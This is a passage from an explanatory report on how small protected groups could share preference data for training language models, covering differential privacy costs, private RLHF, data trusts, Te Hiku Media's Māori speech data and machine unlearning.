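Medicine provides the closest real examples. According to AEPD, hospitals have used federated learning to study brain tumours because no single place had enough data on such a varied disease. A review of genomic research, *Federated Learning*, describes a Canadian network that connects genomic and health data from different provinces while complying with the country's privacy rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Genomic Data Analysis* (2026) reports that federated models for blood cancers predicted patients' outcomes better when they included data from more places. It mentions better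 representation of neglected populations as a proposed benefit, which these projects have not demonstrated.

These projects predict disease, but no small protected group is known to have used federated learning to teach a language model its preferences. Such a group would lack two advantages that the medical projects had. Hospitals already hold diagnoses because they need them for treatment, whereas the group would first have to collect its members' judgements. Doctors can also compare a prediction with what later happens to the patient, but the only way to check a predicted preference is to ask the members.

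## What does differential privacy cost a small group?

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to published results about them, so that the results would look much the same without any one person's record. In a small group, each record makes up a large share of the result, so hiding it takes relatively more noise. The noise reduces accuracy only modestly when a developer asks 60 people one question, but it makes the answers too inaccurate to use when the developer asks a hundred. In model training, accuracy often drops most for people whose records are rare.

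### What epsilon promises

The standard definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, state it as follows for a procedure M and every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a very small probability that this limit fails. If δ is zero, ε also limits how much anyone can learn about a single answer. The table shows how confident the published result could make an employer about one member's answer to a yes-or-no question. The employer already knows how every other member answered and initially thinks this member is equally likely to have said yes or no.

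| Epsilon | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Employer's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

If an association publishes several results about the same people, the epsilons of those results add up. Its privacy budget is the highest total it will accept. Reusing a published result adds nothing to the total, because later calculations that do not go back to the data cannot weaken the guarantee (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023, *SoK*).

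The same epsilon can give very different protection depending on who adds the noise and how much of a person's data it covers. In the central version of differential privacy, a trusted party collects the true answers and adds noise to the result. In the local version, people randomise their own answers before sending them, so nobody else holds the true ones. Either version can protect a single comparison (item-level) or everything one person contributed (user-level). If a rater makes 25 comparisons, each with an item-level epsilon of 1, the rater's user-level epsilon can be as high as 25, which is practically no guarantee.

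Some methods protect only the rater's choice between two answers and treat the prompt as public, but for a small protected group the prompt may be the most sensitive part. Cho and Sun give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are 35, work as a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area and have early-onset Parkinson's disease. Hiding which answer this user preferred would not hide the diagnosis.

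### One question to 60 members

Suppose 60 people with the illness say whether they prefer the plainer of two answers, and their association publishes the share who do, with an epsilon of 1. One member can change the share by at most 1/60. The association draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale to this maximum change divided by epsilon. The standard deviation of the noise is

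√2 × (1/60) / 1 = 0.024

The 60 respondents may also differ by chance from the rest of the group. If the group is evenly divided, this sampling error is √(0.25/60) = 0.065. The sampling error and the privacy noise are independent, so together they come to √(0.065² + 0.024²) = 0.069. The association would get about the same accuracy by asking 53 members and adding no noise, so the noise reduces accuracy about as much as losing seven respondents would.

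Members who trust nobody with their answers can use randomised response, a local method from 1965. Each member gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% when epsilon is 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. If 48 of the 60 prefer the plainer answer, about 38 (64%) will say so. Nobody can be sure that any particular answer is true, but the association knows that members flip their answers 27% of the time, so it can estimate the real share: (0.64 − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27) ≈ 0.80.

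The correction also magnifies the error by a factor of (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1), or 2.16 when epsilon is 1 (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026, *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*). The total error rises to 0.14, as if only 13 members had answered without noise. That may still be accurate enough to detect a clear preference. If 70% of the whole group prefers the plainer answer, the corrected result will show a majority for it about 93% of the time, compared with over 99% under central noise. Weng and colleagues point out that randomised response already matches the theoretical limit for local methods, so a better local algorithm would not help much.

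The table compares the total error for groups of different sizes.

| Members who answer | No privacy | Central noise | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.14 |
| 1,500 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

Central noise shrinks in proportion to the number of people, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. The noise hardly matters with 1,500 respondents, but it is as large as the sampling error with eight, which is about how many members of the group a pool like PRISM's would contain.

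### A hundred questions to the same 60 members

A developer wants to know far more than whether members like plain answers. If the association asks the same 60 people 100 questions and divides a total epsilon of 1 evenly among them, each question gets an epsilon of 0.01, and the noise on each share has a standard deviation of 2.4. The published figures would be useless, since a share must lie between 0 and 1.

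Simple addition of epsilons overstates the total risk when there are many questions. Normally distributed noise allows a tighter calculation, at the price of a small δ. By the usual rule, which Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, restate, a standard deviation slightly above

√(2 × ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ / ε

is enough, where Δ measures how far one person can move the whole list of results. A member who changes all 100 shares by 1/60 moves the list by √100/60, or 0.17, because the changes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Simple addition counts the same change as 100/60, or 1.67. With δ at 0.00001, the noise on each share falls from 2.4 to 0.81. A sharper calculation for the same kind of noise gives about 0.62, which would still swamp the answers.

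The next table applies the simple split and the usual rule to 60 members and a total epsilon of 1.

| Questions | Noise on each share, simple split | Noise on each share, tighter accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.81 |

The simple split is better for fewer than about a dozen questions. Tighter accounting helps a large group a great deal. With it, about 970 members could answer all 100 questions with noise of only 0.05 on each share. It does little for 60 people, who can answer a handful of questions at most.

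Dividing the questions among the members doesn't help either. If a different six members answer each of the ten questions, every question can have the full epsilon of 1, because each person affects only one result. But one answer then changes a share by 1/6 instead of 1/60, so the noise is still 0.24, and the sampling error more than triples.

### Clipping and noise in training

Training a reward model uses the data thousands of times, and each use takes up some of the privacy budget. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, repeats these steps:

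1. The algorithm draws a random batch of records.
2. For each record, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that record.
3. It clips any gradient longer than a limit C, which means shortening it to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, scaled to C, to each number in the total.
5. It divides the total by the batch size and adjusts the parameters slightly.

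Clipping ensures that no record can move the total by more than C, so the developer knows how much noise will hide any one record. For user-level protection, the algorithm clips each person's combined contribution instead.

Clipping and noise both reduce how much a model learns from rare records. The model soon learns to fit common records, and their gradients shrink. It keeps making mistakes on rare records, so their gradients stay large. In ordinary training, these large gradients let a few records correct the model. Clipping shrinks these gradients, and when a batch has only a few rare records, the noise can outweigh their remaining effect.

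*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. The researchers cut the number of eights from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. A batch of 256 images then contained two or three eights and about 28 of each common digit. The clipping limit was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8. Even if all the eights in a batch pushed the model in the same direction, the noise in that direction was typically about a third as large as their combined push. For a common digit, the noise was about 3% as large as the push.

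Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of eights. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced this to 93%, and using both reduced it to 77%. Accuracy on well-represented digits fell only from 99% to 98%. Longer training did not close the gap, and with just 50 eights the private model could not learn the digit at an epsilon below 10.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in language. They trained models to tell positive from negative tweets, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models learned to classify the standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets than the ordinary model did. The task may be harder in practice, because the researchers made it easier by adding a telltale emoji to about 90% of the tweets.

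### Groups that lose more despite their size

Xu and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a lower learning rate. Their private model did far worse on eights, with an accuracy of only 25%, probably in part because of the lower rate. They also tested models that predict income from two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, and found that the smaller group does not always lose more accuracy. In the table, the loss is the fall in accuracy compared with ordinary training.

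| Data | Larger group | Its loss | Smaller group | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, epsilon 6.55 | 5,958 twos | 7 points | 500 eights | 68 points |
| Adult, epsilon 3.1 | 30,527 men | 7 points | 14,695 women | 3 points |
| Dutch, epsilon 2.66 | 30,273 men | 15 points | 30,147 women | 5 points |
| Dutch with fewer women, epsilon 3.29 | 30,000 men | 9 points | 10,000 women | 24 points |

Xu and colleagues found that men lost more accuracy than women in the Adult data, where men supplied two thirds of the records, and in the original Dutch data, where the numbers of men and women were almost equal. When the researchers kept only a third of the Dutch women, the women lost far more accuracy than the men. They conclude that large gradients directly cause the greater loss. Small groups tend to have large gradients, but so do large groups whose records are hard to fit.

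By the same reasoning, private training would do the most damage to preferences that only the group's members hold, because a model cannot learn them from other people's data. The digit and census experiments did not use preference data, though, so the size of the effect on preferences is uncertain.

### Reducing the unequal loss

Better settings can recover much of the lost accuracy without group labels. When Xu and colleagues raised the clipping limit from 1 to 5 at the same epsilon, the loss on eights fell from 68 points to 11, still much larger than the 1.5-point loss on twos.

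Giving each group its own clipping limit brought the losses closer to equal. In each batch, the algorithm counts how many of each group's gradients exceed a basic limit, adds noise to the counts, and raises the limit for groups with high counts. The loss fell to 4 points for eights and 3 for twos. Giving more weight to smaller groups also equalised the losses, but at 15 points each.

Group-specific clipping requires a group label on every record, and its adjustments are less reliable for rare groups. In the digit experiment, the noise on each count had a standard deviation of 8, but a batch contained only two or three examples of the digit 8, so the limit for any one batch must have depended partly on chance. For a group with even fewer records, the adjustment could be little better than a guess.

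Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, combined differential privacy with a training method that focuses on the group with the largest error. In one test, a model learned to classify hair colour from about 163,000 celebrity photos, of which only 1,387 (0.85%) showed blond men. Under ordinary training, adding privacy with an epsilon of about 1 widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 56 percentage points to 77. Under the group-based method, it narrowed the gap from 51 points to 6. With this method, privacy narrowed the gap in four of the five datasets. The researchers suggest that the noise that privacy adds helps by keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely.

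The improvement came with lower overall accuracy on the photos, 87% compared with 93% for ordinary private training. On American product reviews, the group-based method's score fell from 0.90 without privacy to 0.34 at an epsilon of about 1. A smaller gap is little use to a minority if the model has become bad for everyone. This method, too, needs group labels during training, and even the blond men far outnumbered the raters likely to come from a small protected group.

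### Weaker privacy for badly served groups

A trained model's official epsilon is a worst-case bound that applies to everyone. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated how much protection each record received in practice. A record with small gradients hardly changes the model, which therefore reveals little about it. In a standard set of small photographs, individual epsilons ranged from 1.0 to the official maximum of 7.8.

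The records that the model handled worst generally had the least protection. The average epsilon for pictures of cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44.2% higher than for cars, the class with the highest. When a model classified faces by gender, the average epsilon was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the one with the highest. Simulated attacks to identify which images the model had trained on showed a similar disparity.

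Size was not the only cause here either, since the best-served racial group was the second smallest of four. But members of a small group with unusual preferences could easily be among those with the longest gradients. They would then get a less accurate model than other people and less privacy, though never less privacy than the official guarantee. Yu and colleagues warn that giving more weight to badly served records would widen this gap in privacy.

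### Private RLHF in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods apply differential privacy directly to preference data. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect all of a user's choices together but treat the prompts and answers as public. They show that randomised response fails in this setting. If a total epsilon of 8 is split across 50 comparisons per user, each choice gets an epsilon of only 0.16, and a user would report the true preference just 54% of the time. Asking each user more questions increases the final error, because the extra noise outweighs the extra data.

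Their own method, AUP-RLHF, averages the gradients of each user's comparisons. If most users in a batch have similar averages, the method removes outliers and adds noise to the mean of the rest. Because the remaining users agree closely, hiding any one of them takes less noise. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each, GPT-4 compared the tuned model's summaries with those of the model before this tuning. The tuned model won 39% of the time at an epsilon of 3, so private training had made it worse, and 63% of the time at an epsilon of 8. An epsilon of 8 gives only a weak formal guarantee, and 1,800 users is more than PRISM has.

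Removing outliers could be a serious problem for a small group. The algorithm always drops a user whose average gradient is close to those of fewer than half the users in the batch. Members who disagree with the majority on only a few questions would probably stay in, because the average covers all their comparisons. If the group's members disagree with the majority on most questions, the algorithm could remove them all. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

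Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt, and apply differential privacy only to the reward model. They leave the language model unchanged and train a linear layer to score its answers. To respond to a prompt, the language model generates several answers and the private reward model picks the best. This step does not use the preference data again, so it causes no further privacy loss.

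The reward model, trained on 32,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, agreed with people's choices on new pairs 58.9% of the time at an epsilon of 0.5, 59.4% at 1 and 59.7% at 2. Accuracy hardly changed with epsilon, probably because a simple linear layer can learn only a limited amount from a fixed language model. Two methods that also add noise to the language model's training scored 52% to 53%, barely better than chance.

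These epsilons are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues, but they apply to one comparison rather than one person. For someone who contributed 25 comparisons, an epsilon of 0.5 for each adds up to 12.5. The methods also can't be compared exactly, because Cho and Sun had to measure the preferences of the reward model and the language models in different ways.

One result in their theory compares two possible worlds in which people's preferences differ only in one rare context, which could be a question that only people with a certain illness ask. Differential privacy limits how much the few records that distinguish these worlds can affect the model, however good the algorithm is. The theory also suggests that the error that privacy adds grows quickly as data become scarce. With epsilon and the complexity of the reward model fixed, halving the number of comparisons roughly doubles the ordinary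 error term but quadruples the privacy term.

Earlier researchers designed special training formulas for data from raters who randomise their own choices. Weng and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual method, which picks the model that makes the observed choices most probable, is nearly optimal as long as its formula accounts for the known rate at which raters flip their choices. They also tighten the error bounds for data in which some choices are wrong for other reasons, such as recording errors or sabotage. If 1% of choices are corrupted before the raters randomise them, the resulting error term is now proportional to 0.01 rather than to its square root, 0.1, as in the earlier bound. If the corruption happens afterwards, the factor of 2.16 at an epsilon of 1 multiplies this term too.

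Neither the earlier bounds nor the improved ones solve the problem of missing answers. In the fixed-dataset version, the error also grows when the data contains few answers like those the best model would give.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cho and Sun break down their main results by group. Cho and Sun train a single reward model and leave groups with different preferences to future work. The theory of Weng and colleagues assumes one reward function for everyone. To find out how much worse privacy makes the results for a real small group, researchers would need to compare private and ordinary training on its members' judgements.

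### Facts about the whole group

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals because of any one person's participation, but it does not hide what the members of a group have in common. Suppose 57 of 60 migrants without legal residence tell an association that they avoid hospitals for fear of being reported. With an epsilon of 1, the published share will probably be within a few points of 95%. Someone who knows that a neighbour has no residence permit can then infer that the neighbour probably avoids hospitals, even if the neighbour never answered the survey. An accurate statistic can therefore harm the whole group. Differential privacy allows this because the result would have been almost the same with or without any one member.

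The guarantee is also weaker for people whose answers are correlated. If four relatives with an inherited illness all answer alike, someone who knows this can treat their answers as one, so an epsilon of 1 per person becomes an epsilon of 4 for the family.

An association could try to hide the group's view by treating all 60 members as a single record. To keep epsilon at 1 for the whole group, it would have to set epsilon at 1/60 for each member. The noise on a single share would then have a standard deviation of 1.4, so the developer would learn practically nothing about what the group wants.

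## Can a data trust or a community-held dataset give consent that works?

Even if all 60 migrants in the hospital survey gave valid consent, the published result would still expose neighbours who had never heard of the survey. Individual consent determines who may use one person's answers but gives other people no say over what those answers reveal about them. Data trusts, cooperatives and community-held datasets let a group make some of these decisions together and give it more bargaining power with developers. However, they cannot stop a member from telling a developer what the group is like.

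### What one member can reveal about the rest

Many inherited metabolic diseases are recessive, so children develop the disease only if they inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. If a rater with healthy parents mentions having such a disease, this reveals that each full brother or sister has about a one-in-four chance of having it too, even though the siblings haven't agreed to share anything.

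The preferences of people who take part can also reveal a lot about those who don't. If 80% of a population of 3,000 would choose the same answer, a developer can nearly always identify that answer by asking seven randomly chosen members. Even if 2,900 people refused to take part, the preferences of the other 100 could show roughly what the rest want, unless those who refused think very differently.

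The Havasupai, a people of several hundred who live in the Grand Canyon, suffered this kind of harm. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, and most of them expected it to be used to study diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the people's ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account of their origins. Donors had signed a broad consent form, so the university could argue that it had permission. In 2010 it paid a total of $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining samples. But research on inbreeding or origins concerns every Havasupai, including those who gave no blood.

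Some Māori reject the idea that information about a family or tribe belongs to individuals. A speaker in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* argues that it is "inherently collective" because many people hold it at any one time.

### Trusts, cooperatives and Indigenous data governance

Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), propose that people pool their legal rights over their data and let trustees exercise them. Trustees owe the people they serve undivided loyalty, so they could not also act for a developer that wants the data. People could choose among many trusts with different aims, and switch if theirs disappointed them. Delacroix and Lawrence reject data ownership as a remedy because they consider it unlikely and inadequate.

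Existing law only partly fits this plan. The Living Library's *Data types data doubts data trusts* summarises an argument that American trust law cannot support a single kind of trust for everything called data, from personal details to trade secrets. In Europe, the preamble to the EU's Data Governance Act states that people cannot waive their rights under the GDPR. Trustees there can advise members and negotiate for them, but each member must still consent to the use of sensitive data.

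A data cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each. Under the Data Governance Act, its main tasks include helping members discuss how others may use their data, and negotiating terms before they consent. Members can change a cooperative's policy by majority vote, whereas trustees must follow the trust's written terms even if most beneficiaries now want something else.

The Act also created a register of data altruism organisations, which collect data that people donate for purposes such as health research. The Spanish government's *Data Altruism Organisations* explains that donors can be compensated only for their costs, so these organisations could not share licence income with them. DATALOG, a non-profit association from Barcelona, was one of the first to register (datos.gob.es, 2026). Few others followed, and MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission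 due to low uptake* reports that the Commission gave up its plan for a common rulebook.

The Data Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would make registration voluntary for data intermediaries, which include cooperatives. A registered intermediary could not use the data for its own purposes. It would have to keep a log and act in people's best interest when helping them exercise their rights. If it ignored an order to comply, it would lose its official label and its place on the register.

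The draft's reason for the change is that compulsory rules imposed unnecessary costs on a young market. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* objects that the draft risks upsetting the balance between data sharing and independent oversight. Lighter rules would make it cheaper for a small association to start a trust, but members of an unregistered trust could rely only on its terms and general law such as the GDPR. The old Act applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a replacement.

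Indigenous peoples have developed their own principles for governing data. In the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada drew up OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Under OCAP, a community owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, can see it wherever it is held, and ideally holds the data itself. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). A developer usually has no legal duty to follow either set of principles unless it signs a contract requiring it to.

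| Form | Who decides | Duty to members | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Undivided loyalty, which courts can enforce | Moves to another trust or withdraws |
| Data cooperative | Members, by vote | Set by its rules and by company or cooperative law | Resigns and withdraws the data |
| Data altruism organisation | Each donor, for the purposes on offer | To use the data only for those purposes | Withdraws consent |
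| Indigenous data governance | The people's own authorities | Set by the people's law and custom | Can withhold personal data, but the group keeps its claim to shared knowledge |

### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit radio station in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known example of a community that holds its own data and builds AI with them. Five iwi, or tribes, own it collectively, according to RNZ (2024), the national public broadcaster. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how the station set out to digitise decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. The local tribes gave permission. The station's managers built their own platform because putting the recordings on Facebook or YouTube would have let those companies use them as they liked.

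They also wanted software that could transcribe the recordings, but few people knew the language well enough to prepare the training data. So the station asked people to read sentences aloud, and offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. The station promised to act as kaitiaki, or guardian, while contributors would still own their audio.

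The team's first model, adapted from open-source software, reached 86% accuracy. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the share of words the model got wrong fell from 27% to 10%. A 27% error rate does not match 86% accuracy, so the early figures probably come from different tests. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives 92% accuracy for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes it with English.

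The station's language specialists can hold back a model even when its error rate has fallen. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. One new version made fewer errors overall but sometimes broke such words into nonsense. The specialists refused to release it until the engineers had added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and over 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech.

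The station also made its own test, with 37 speakers. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that the model improved on the speech of elders born before 1930 but did slightly worse on some younger speakers. They accepted this because the community's priority was to restore the elders' way of speaking. A developer that looked only at the average error would probably have chosen differently. They keep the test private to protect the community's control over it, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check the published error rates.

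The Kaitiakitanga licence governs access to the data. It requires users to respect Māori values, stay within what contributors agreed to, and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. Papa Reo's *papareo api*, the page for the station's language tools, extends this protection to models derived from the data. The licence also bans uses such as discrimination and surveillance, according to The Spinoff. In 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that only Te Hiku had used the licence and that there were doubts about whether anyone could enforce it. A New Zealand government lab has also made it the default for cultural content, according to *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* on Digital.govt.nz.

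The station has refused to host its archive with Facebook or YouTube, and has stopped working with data scientists who mainly wanted access to the data. It publicly opposed Lionbridge, a translation company that was collecting te reo data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, criticised the language-learning company Duolingo for seeking Māori speakers' data so it could sell services back to Māori. But neither the station nor its licence could stop individual speakers from working with these companies.

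Te Hiku had advantages that few small protected groups share. New Zealand has about 71,000 fluent speakers of te reo, and they could enter a public competition under their own names, which people who hide an illness or their immigration status could not do.

### A civic data trust that never opened

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a high-tech district on Toronto's waterfront. In 2018 it proposed a civic data trust to oversee the data that sensors would collect there. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts* attributes some of the sudden interest in data trusts to this proposal. It also warns that large, well-financed organisations seeking to maximise data sharing are shaping the debate.

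In its 2019 plan, Sidewalk Labs acknowledged that its proposed data trust would not be a trust in the legal sense, so it would not have owed residents a trustee's undivided loyalty. Critics objected that the company wanting the data had designed the body that would oversee it. In October 2019, Sidewalk Labs dropped the idea and left data governance to public authorities. It abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty. Since the body never operated, nobody knows how well it would have protected residents. But a patients' association has good reason to be wary if a developer offers to design and run a trust for it.

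### How a trust for preference data could work

No small protected group is known to run a trust for its preference data, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose 1,000 residents of a city have the illness that affects half a percent of people, and 300 of them belong to a patients' association that sets up a trust. Sixty members agree to make 25 comparisons each, for a total of 1,500.

The trust would need two kinds of agreement. Members would first decide together which topics a developer may ask about, and could exclude, say, questions about the police or about having children. Each rater would then consent separately to the use of their own judgements, so the group could veto a use but could not consent to one on a member's behalf.

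Everyone in the dataset has the illness, so being in it labels a person as part of the group. The trust could store the ratings under codes and let the association keep the names, so that a thief would need to break into both to link ratings to names. It should also remove personal stories from the prompts, because a developer might recognise a member from them.

The next decision is what to license.

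| What the developer receives | What it could do against members' wishes | What the trust can do after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Coded comparisons | Copy them, reuse them or try to identify raters | Demand deletion |
| A copy of a trained reward model | Ask it about any subject, at any time | Supply a new version and demand deletion of the old one |
| Scores from a reward model that the trust runs | Store the scores and train an imitation | Retrain the model or end access |

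The trust keeps the most control if it supplies only the reward model's scores. It can refuse questions on excluded topics and notice if a developer asks far more than it needs. But a developer that collects scores for 10,000 pairs of answers could train a fairly good copy of the reward model, so the contract would have to forbid copying. A reward model trained on 60 people may also be inaccurate, and the only way to check is to compare its scores with members' judgements on new questions.

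Auditing is harder once information leaves the trust. The contract could require the developer to record which models it tuned with the scores and let an independent auditor inspect those records. The trust could also ask members to compare the tuned model with the old one, which would show whether they benefit but not whether the developer had secretly used the scores for something else.

Paying raters individually creates a privacy problem. If a developer paid $20,000 and the trust divided it equally among the 60 raters, each would receive $333, and the payment would create a bank record linking them to the illness. A common fund for the whole group avoids this and also benefits members who took no part but whose preferences the data reveal. Te Hiku's licence likewise directs benefits to the Māori people as a whole.

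### Leaving after a model has been trained

If one rater leaves, the trust can delete that person's 25 comparisons and retrain its small reward model on the other 1,475, which should take minutes. Removing the rater's influence from the developer's language model is much harder. Each training step changes parameters that earlier steps have already changed, so the developer can't subtract one person's share at the end. It would have to go back to the version before the tuning and repeat the tuning without that person's data. If the developer has since trained newer models on the tuned model's answers, some of the influence may survive in those models.

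Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole system. Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), split the training data into parts and train a separate model on each. When someone leaves, only the models that used their data need retraining. This guarantees that their data no longer influence the system, but it suits a small group badly. If the trust split its 60 raters into ten equal parts, each model would learn from only six people.

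Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer appears to retain the data. They need much less computation than retraining, but the removal can be reversed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested several methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed, and 83% after the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Later methods may be more robust, but retraining without the data remains the clearest guarantee in 2026, because a model that passes a test for removal may still retain data the test missed.

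Even perfect unlearning removes only what one person contributed. If the other 59 raters share that person's preferences, the model will still predict them. Withdrawing can also expose the person, since a developer that compares the reward model before and after can estimate how they judged. The trust could reduce this risk by processing withdrawals in batches every few months, but people would then have to wait for their data to be removed.

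A trust can make withdrawal easier by planning for it. It could license its scores for one generation of a model, so the developer has to ask again before tuning the next. It could also require the developer to put the group's preferences in a separate adapter, the kind of add-on that some federated systems use. Deleting the adapter removes its effect on the model exactly, provided nobody has copied it or trained another model on the answers the model gave while using it.

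### Elections, dissent and cost

If 60 of the association's 300 members vote to elect a trustee, 31 votes are enough to choose the person who negotiates over information about all 1,000 people with the illness. Those with the most to fear from exposure are the least likely to join or vote. Te Hiku can rely on tribes with their own institutions, but people who share only a diagnosis have no comparable institutions.

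Even with such institutions, people still disagree over who may speak for a group. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, the Māori scholar Taiuru praises Te Hiku's work but argues that the station had a conflict of interest when it criticised Lionbridge, because both wanted to digitise the language. In his view, no person or tribe owns te reo, and its survival depends on everyone using it everywhere. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the station's test favours the dialect of the far north and has more men than women among its speakers (23 to 14).

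A duty of loyalty helps because trustees owe it to every beneficiary, including those who voted against them or did not vote. A trust's terms could name everyone with the illness as a beneficiary, bar trustees with a stake in a competing product, and require some trustees to be chosen by lot. These terms would not make the trustees fully representative, but the alternative is usually a developer that chooses whom to ask and has no duty of loyalty to the group.

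Members may also disagree with a decision. Under the double rule, someone who objects to a licence can keep their own judgements out, although the others' judgements will still reveal something about them. Someone who wants to share when the group has refused can go directly to the developer. Trustees should also tell developers how divided the members are, because a reward model that turns a 60-40 split into a single preference would hide the views of the minority within the group, just as the wider majority's preferences can hide the group's.

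Cost is a serious obstacle for a few hundred people. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding for Te Hiku's work, or about $6,000 for each of the 2,500 people who made the first recordings. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes a seven-year, government-funded project meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools. A preference trust would be far cheaper than a speech system, but it would still need legal advice, secure computers and someone to run it. If that cost $60,000 a year, it would be $200 for each of the association's 300 members. Twenty such groups could share a larger trust, which would cost each member $30 a year if the total were $180,000.

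Sharing lowers the cost but creates a more attractive target, because one break-in could expose 6,000 people instead of 300. Storing names and ratings separately reduces the danger from thieves, but it may not help against a government with a court order, since even loyal trustees are bound by the law. Migrants without legal residence are probably safest if nobody makes a membership list.

### The right to refuse

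Some groups may want no part in training at all. Tahu Kukutai, who co-founded the Māori data sovereignty network, told the Pulitzer Center that the British used early colonial censuses of the tribes to track the success of assimilation. People with such a history can understand the benefits of training and still refuse. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig regards information as a living treasure for people to look after rather than own, and wants Māori data to stay under Māori control.

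A group can refuse some uses and allow others. It could let a developer test a model with its members but not train on their answers. It could also keep the resulting tool to itself. Keegan, a researcher, helped build a synthetic Māori voice from one woman's speech and has not released the voice publicly. According to Telkom University, he is discussing guardianship with her three tribes.

If a group refuses consent, the model will still answer questions about the group from whatever other people have written. A group that wants a chatbot to avoid a sacred subject has to tell the developer roughly what that subject is. It could reveal less by agreeing on a general rule, for example that the chatbot refers all questions about the group's ceremonies to the community.

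## What can be learned by asking a group directly?

In direct elicitation, members of a group meet, discuss a chatbot's answers, and agree on rules, examples and test questions. The developer receives only what they agreed on. It can train on a rule such as "refer all questions about our ceremonies to the community" without learning anything about an individual. Whoever runs the meeting still learns who took part, so members need an organiser they trust.

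A meeting is better for learning what concerns members have than how many members share each one. If 20% of a group share a concern, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen members has it. For a concern that 5% share, the chance is 46% with 12 people and 90% with 44. Someone who raises a concern can also explain it, which helps a developer deal with cases that nobody at the meeting thought of.

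### Focus groups on chatbot answers

For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Experts on abusive speech first listed hostile themes for each group. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on these themes and chose six to ten for each session. They looked for borderline cases because people would have had little to discuss if an answer was obviously harmless or vile.

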